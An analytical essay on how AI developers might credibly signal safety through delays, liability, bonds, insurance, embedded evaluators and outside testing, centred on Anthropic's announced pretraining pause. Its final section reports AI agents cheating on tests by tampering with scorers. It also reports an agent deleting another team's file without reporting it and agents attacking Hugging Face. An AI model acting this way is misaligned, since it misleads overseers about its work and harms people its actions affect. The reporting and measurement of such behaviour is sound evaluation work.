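The brief's examples include investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. It classes Anthropic's earlier decision, to hold back its Claude chatbot until a rival had released something comparable, as an installment cost.

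Patell and Guest explain why sunk and installment costs may fail to separate good governments from bad ones. A government must bear these costs however it behaves later, so they give it no new reason to keep its word. An aggressive government may also gain more from being trusted than a peaceful one, and so be willing to accept higher costs. A careless AI developer could likewise accept a short delay to win lighter regulation and then resume racing.

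They find reducible costs more promising, especially if a government puts assets in escrow that it forfeits if it breaks its promise, much like a performance bond. But they warn that a sum large enough today might seem trivial to a country that advanced AI had made far richer. A bond for an AI developer would have the same problem if it stayed the same size while the developer grew.

Nobody has published a figure for what the delay cost Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of progress would have taken about twelve weeks the year before. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports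 that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety projects.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, according to ABC News. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise does not suggest that investors expected the delay to be expensive. If the delay pleased investors, a careless developer would also have good reason to announce one.

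### Who can check the delay

Outsiders can't see when a company starts a training run, or when it had planned to. In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. A third saw the transfer of staff as a further real sacrifice, but also believed that safety problems had recently slowed OpenAI by about as much, so Anthropic would have lost less by waiting.

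A careless developer could announce a pause but keep everyone working on capabilities. It would lose much less than a careful developer that really paused, so the announcement is only as informative as the evidence that the pause was real.

Some of that evidence could come from embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving an outside team, such as METR, ongoing employee-like access. The company has since begun doing so. These evaluators could compare the old training schedule with the new one and see what the transferred employees were working on.

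Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators would be independent. Banks have supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An AI company's evaluators would lack that backing, and those on modest salaries might hope for a job at the company they were checking. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron. He wrote before the delay, but his objection applies to anyone Anthropic allows in to confirm it.

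Other critics thought Anthropic was doing too little. Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic's own trial period is 14 days. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considered even the longer periods "too fast". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Common Dreams' *Hit the Brakes* (2026) reported that lawmakers had already responded to Amodei's September essay by calling for liability laws.

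Amodei could be sincere even if Anthropic's voluntary wait is short, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would slow all of them. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. Whether this delay qualifies depends largely on facts that only Anthropic and its evaluators can see.

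### Seven signals on one scale

To compare these signals, suppose that a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm to outsiders, and a careless one has a 10% chance. Each has $100 billion, and the law would not otherwise make either pay. Being thought careful is still worth $1 billion a year. The two pledges are the testing promises described above, and the other terms are as follows:

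- Capped liability pays up to $1 billion.
- Insurance covers the first $2 billion of liability that the developer has accepted, at a fair price for its own risk.
- A real delay costs $1.2 billion, but the careful developer recovers $400 million because it would have paid for the safety work anyway.
- The bond is $10 billion in cash, which costs 5% a year to tie up and which the developer forfeits if it causes the accident.

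The table ranks the signals by what they would cost a careless developer that imitated a careful one.

| Signal | Yearly cost, careful | Yearly cost, careless | Harms it concerns | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pledge | $5 million | $50 million | Any that the promised tests might reveal | Staff, and occasionally outsiders |
| Capped liability | $10 million | $100 million | Harm that victims can prove, up to the cap | Courts |
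| Enforceable pledge | $12.5 million | $125 million | Any that the promised tests might reveal | The state, with help from staff |
| Bought insurance | $20 million | $200 million | Harm the policy doesn't exclude, up to its limit | The insurer |
| Paid delay | $800 million | $1.2 billion, or almost nothing if faked | Any that extra safety work might prevent | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| Posted bond | $600 million | $1.5 billion | The accident defined in the bond | The bondholder or an arbiter |
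| Uncapped liability | $200 million | $2 billion | Harm that victims can prove, up to the developer's assets | Courts |

Only the last three would cost the careless developer more than the $1 billion it would gain. Uncapped liability is the best signal because it is the most expensive to imitate and costs a careful developer less than a bond or a delay. Publishing the price of their insurance would also distinguish the two developers, since the careless one pays ten times as much, but just having a policy doesn't.

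The ranking depends on the terms. Liability capped at $10 billion would cost the careless developer $1 billion, just enough to deter it. Uncapped liability would be a much weaker signal if courts already made developers pay half of the harm and victims could prove only half of their cases. The promise would then add only $500 million a year to the careless developer's costs, so both developers would make it. In that case, a bond on an easily checked event might work better.

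For a harm as severe as human extinction, even a bare safety pledge is better evidence of a developer's care than accepted liability. A promise to pay compensation for extinction costs the developer nothing, because no one would be left to collect. But if a developer pledged to run safety tests and skipped them, people could find out and punish it before any catastrophe.

The bond on promised tests described earlier has the same advantage over a bond forfeited after an accident. It would penalize a careless developer before an accident happened, even one too large for anyone to compensate.

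### Wealth and confidence

A developer might accept liability because it is rich or confident rather than careful.

A larger developer may gain more from a good reputation, so it may accept liability even if it is careless. Suppose a careless developer had three times as much business, and a reputation for care were worth $3 billion a year to it. If its chance of an accident were still 10%, uncapped liability would cost it only $2 billion, so it would make the promise. If its risk also tripled, the promise would cost $6 billion and it would not. A large developer's promise is therefore most misleading for accidents that don't become more likely as it gains customers, such as an agent escaping during an internal test.

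Small careful developers may be unable to send the same signals. Suppose a start-up is a tenth of the size, so it gains $100 million a year from being thought careful and has to post only $1 billion. If it has to pay 12% a year to raise the cash instead of 5%, the bond would cost it $130 million a year on average, and it would not post one. The public couldn't tell it from a careless developer that also posted no bond.

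Uncapped liability doesn't require cash in advance. But one accident could bankrupt the start-up, while a $20 billion payment would take only a fifth of the larger developer's money. Regulators could base the required promise on revenue, though victims of a small developer would then receive less. They could also accept other evidence from small firms, such as an outside inspection.

Developers' confidence in their own safety also affects whether they accept liability, which makes acceptance harder to interpret. Suppose half of all developers are careful. If 90% of the careful ones accept uncapped liability, and 30% of the careless ones do too because they underrate their own risk, then acceptance raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to 75%. But people who worry about accidents may both take more care and be more reluctant to risk the company. If only 40% of careful developers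 accepted liability and 60% of careless ones did, acceptance would lower that chance from 50% to 40%. Nobody has measured these percentages for AI developers.

A developer could accept liability because it is overconfident about its model's safety. Overconfidence is less likely to explain a voluntary delay, since a developer that sees little danger has little reason to wait, but the developer could be delaying the model for good publicity. Both actions would be harder to explain in these ways if the delay were verified and the liability uncapped.

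### Testing the models directly

Outsiders could also test the models themselves instead of relying on signals. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

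| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so developers seem to differ in ways that outsiders can measure. But Google's two models differed almost as much as the best and worst models in the table, so a single result is better evidence about a model than about its developer. Google had also scored well above average on the White House commitments, and that score did not predict that one of its later models would cheat so often.

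For common failures like these, I think the public learns more from a good test than from any of the seven signals. Nobody has to guess at the developer's motives, and small companies can do as well as large ones. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass.

Tests are less informative about rare harms. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. That seems reasonable, but a low rate of cheating on minor tasks doesn't prove that a model is safe. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use.

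Models can also undermine the tests by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and notes that a model that cheats may seem to have an ability it lacks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules.

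Gray Swan tests released models, so its results can't show how well a developer guards its model weights, how it uses more capable models internally, or whether it would delay a launch after a bad result. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards, so tests of OpenAI's public models might not have revealed the danger. Signals are most useful for questions like these, where the developer knows much more than any outside tester.

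A developer could also stake money on a test, for example by promising to pay $1 billion into a safety research fund if Gray Swan found that its next model cheated in more than 5% of runs. The promise would cost little for the developer of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, but the developer of a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash would almost certainly have to pay. The promise itself would therefore give the public evidence about the model before anyone outside had tested it.
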